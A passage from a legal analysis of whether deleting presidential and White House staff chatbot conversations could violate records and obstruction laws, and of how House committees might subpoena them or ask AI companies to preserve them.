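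That precedent fits a chatbot conversation on an aide's personal account quite well, and it might fit an official prompt that Trump created on Musk's phone. But a lawsuit can recover only records that still exist, and the Attorney General decides whether to bring one. An Attorney General who serves Trump is unlikely to sue Musk for a record of Trump's conversation, but one who takes office in 2029 might if Musk still has it.

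### Which crimes a deletion could be

The PRA has no criminal penalties. Its only express sanction is in section 2209, the 20-day copying rule. A covered employee can be disciplined if a supervisor decides that they intentionally violated the rule, but the sanction doesn't apply to the President. It also may not apply to chatbot use, since the section covers messaging accounts.

Prosecutors would have to use general criminal statutes, each of which fits a chatbot imperfectly.

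| Section of the criminal code | What it prohibits | Maximum prison term | Difficulty with a chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2071 | Willfully and unlawfully destroying, hiding or removing a record filed in a public office or with a public officer | 3 years | A conversation that exists only on a company's server may never have been filed anywhere |
| 641 | Stealing government records or property, or disposing of them without authority | 10 years, or 1 year if the value is $1,000 or less | It is unclear whether deleting one's own chat counts, or what the chat is worth |
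| 1519 | Destroying records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation or other business | 20 years | A congressional inquiry probably isn't agency business |
| 1505 | Corruptly obstructing an inquiry by a chamber of Congress or one of its committees | 5 years | A letter from two minority members probably isn't a committee inquiry |
| 1512(c) | Corruptly destroying a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, including one before Congress | 20 years | The proceeding need not have started, but the person must have had it in mind |

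Congress wrote Section 2071 for people who destroy official papers, and its wording suits papers that have been filed. The statute fits if an aide copies a conversation with Claude into the White House system and later destroys the copy. If she deletes the conversation from her own account the same day, a defense lawyer would say that nobody had filed it. On that reading, the law treats an aide who never saves her conversations more leniently than one who saves them and later destroys them.

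The obstruction laws are more useful after an investigation has begun. An aide who deleted a conversation about Venezuela in February 2027, after an Oversight Committee subpoena, would face a serious risk of prosecution under sections 1505 and 1512(c). If she deleted it this December because she expected the subpoena, she could also violate section 1512(c).

All of these offenses require a guilty state of mind, so it is not a crime to forget to export a conversation, or to let a company erase it on schedule without realizing it was a record. An aide who deleted a chatbot exchange in April 2026 could also point out that OLC had just called the Act unconstitutional. That excuse is much weaker for anything she deleted after the injunction took effect on May 26.

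Prosecuting Trump himself would be harder still. The Justice Department has long held that it cannot indict a sitting President. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave former Presidents immunity for the use of their core constitutional powers, and at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts. Managing official records looks like an official act, although Trump's lawyers would have to argue that deleting a chat was official conduct while perhaps also arguing that the chat itself was personal. The earlier documents case offers little guidance because a grand jury indicted Trump in 2023 for keeping classified material after he left office and for obstruction, not for violating the PRA, and a judge dismissed the case before trial.

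Aides are more exposed to prosecution, but federal prosecutors currently answer to Trump, and he can pardon federal crimes. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so a new administration could charge an aide over a December 2025 deletion until December 2030, almost two years after Trump's term ends, unless he had pardoned her.

### What changes when the letter becomes a subpoena

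As members of the minority, Garcia and Raskin could ask the White House for answers but not compel them. The Washington Examiner's *Oversight Democrats seek interviews with White House officials over Epstein* (2026) called an earlier request by Garcia a long shot for that reason. House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to the Honorable Susie Wiles*, which sought records about the Insurrection Act, said that House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate "any matter" at "any time", but the majority decides how the committee uses that authority.

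A minority letter can still have some legal effect. *Advice For Responding To Minority Preservation Letters* (Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk, 2026) explains that a duty to preserve evidence most commonly begins when an investigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable. The three lawyers, whose firm advises companies facing such inquiries, recommend taking the letters seriously because subpoenas may follow. House Republicans reportedly sent more than 500 requests before they won the chamber in 2022. After the October 28 letter and the November election, White House staff would struggle to claim that they had not expected a committee to take an interest in their chatbots.

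From January, the committees can issue subpoenas. Scharf's threat of investigations shouldn't stop them. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for legislative acts, and the Supreme Court held in 1975 that issuing a subpoena in an authorized investigation counts as a legislative act. The Court's 2020 decision in *Trump v. Mazars* is a more serious obstacle.

House committees had subpoenaed Trump's financial records from his accounting firm and his banks. Their lawyers argued that a valid legislative purpose was enough, as it usually is. Trump's lawyers wanted the committees to prove a specific and pressing need. The justices rejected both positions and told lower courts to weigh four things, which would apply to chatbots roughly as follows:

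- **Whether the purpose justifies involving the President.** The Court said Congress may not use a President as a "case study" for general legislation. A bill on chatbots in the workplace would be a poor reason to read Trump's prompts. A bill extending section 2209 to AI is much better, because presidential recordkeeping is its actual subject.
- **How broad the subpoena is.** "All AI prompts since January 20, 2025" invites defeat. A request for the December 2025 exchange about Venezuela is narrow.
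- **What evidence supports the purpose.** The committees would do well to have a draft bill and an explanation of the gap in the current law. The line about a "Hitler-friendly chatbot" would help only the President's lawyers.
- **How heavily it burdens the President.** Exporting one saved conversation takes little time, though a series of such demands could become a way for Congress to wear down a rival branch.

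The committees would therefore do best to start with the White House's chatbot policies, its contracts with the chatbot companies and its archiving settings. Those documents would give Congress most of the information it needs to amend the law, and staff could produce them without revealing any of the President's prompts.

The White House would probably also claim executive privilege, the President's qualified right to keep his deliberations confidential, over the conversation itself. Trump made no such claim over the financial records his accountant held in *Mazars*, so in this respect a Grok transcript is harder to get. The closest precedent favors the White House. In 1974 the appeals court in Washington refused the Senate Watergate committee's request for recordings of Nixon's conversations. It held that a committee must show that privileged material is critical to its work, and observed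 that lawmakers can usually legislate without an exact reconstruction of past events.

The committees would answer that the privilege exists to protect candor between a President and his advisers, and that this reason does not apply to Grok. They could add that Musk was in the room. The White House would reply that Trump's questions show what he was thinking before a military operation, regardless of who or what answered them. No court appears to have decided whether a President's questions to a chatbot are privileged. The White House's argument has some force for the prompts but less for the outputs, which reveal his thinking only indirectly.

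Delay also helps the White House. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House Counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021, after Trump had left office. The *Mazars* dispute took more than three years to settle. The committees could instead ask prosecutors to bring contempt of Congress charges against an official who defied a subpoena, but the Justice Department declines such cases when the President has claimed privilege. A subpoena served early in 2027 might not produce a transcript before January 2029, when the National Archives takes custody of the records anyway. But nobody could safely delete the conversation as soon as the subpoena was served, and even OLC accepted that a proper subpoena might require preserving it.

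Congress could also refuse to fund White House chatbot accounts that don't archive conversations automatically. OLC denies that funding the White House lets Congress regulate how a President works, but a condition on buying software is modest. The condition wouldn't cover a free account on a private phone. A President could also veto the bill containing it, but would then go without the bill's other funding.

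### Going to the companies

The preservation requests that Garcia and Subramanyam sent to Truth Social and X in October 2025 are a model for a more direct method. New India Abroad's *Subramanyam launches probe into Trump's Truth Social, X messages* identifies the recipients as Devin Nunes, who ran Truth Social, and Anthony Armstrong, X's chief financial officer, but Subramanyam's office said both requests went to chief executives.

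The letter to X may already cover part of the Grok dispute, because preservation letters often cover material created after they are sent as well as existing material. Trump's session with Grok took place six weeks after the request, give or take a few weeks. If he used Grok through his own X account, the exchange is arguably "content" or "data" that X had been asked to save. But the letter was about officials messaging one another, and it wouldn't cover a session on Musk's account or in Grok's separate app.

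X could also have ignored the request, since a preservation letter from the minority binds neither the company nor the White House. Under the Stored Communications Act, a federal agency can require a provider of electronic communications or storage to preserve an account for 90 days, renewable once, while the agency seeks a court order. Garcia couldn't use that procedure even if he became chairman, because Congress isn't an agency. It is also unsettled which chatbot services the law covers.

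Still, a letter would influence a company's decisions. Cooke and colleagues advise recipients to identify the relevant systems and time periods promptly and to record why they kept or discarded material, because investigators may later examine those decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity have reasons to stay on good terms with a House majority. But their customers expect deleted chats to disappear, and a request to "preserve everything" from White House staff without naming them would force the companies to guess which accounts to search. A committee would get further by asking first for the accounts that the White House bought, which the companies can find in their contracts.

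It is much easier to get a company to preserve a conversation than to hand it over. In *Mazars*, the justices applied the same scrutiny to subpoenas served on accountants and banks as they would have to one served on Trump, so the committees can't avoid the four questions by subpoenaing xAI instead. The company might also argue that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose a user's messages to Congress. Neither obstacle prevents xAI from keeping a copy during the dispute.

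A letter to xAI about the December session should describe the meeting as well as ask for Trump's account, because the account used may have been Musk's. A second letter should go to Musk personally, since he may be the only person who knows whose phone it was. Garcia has written to private citizens before, including Kushner and Trump's sons in November.
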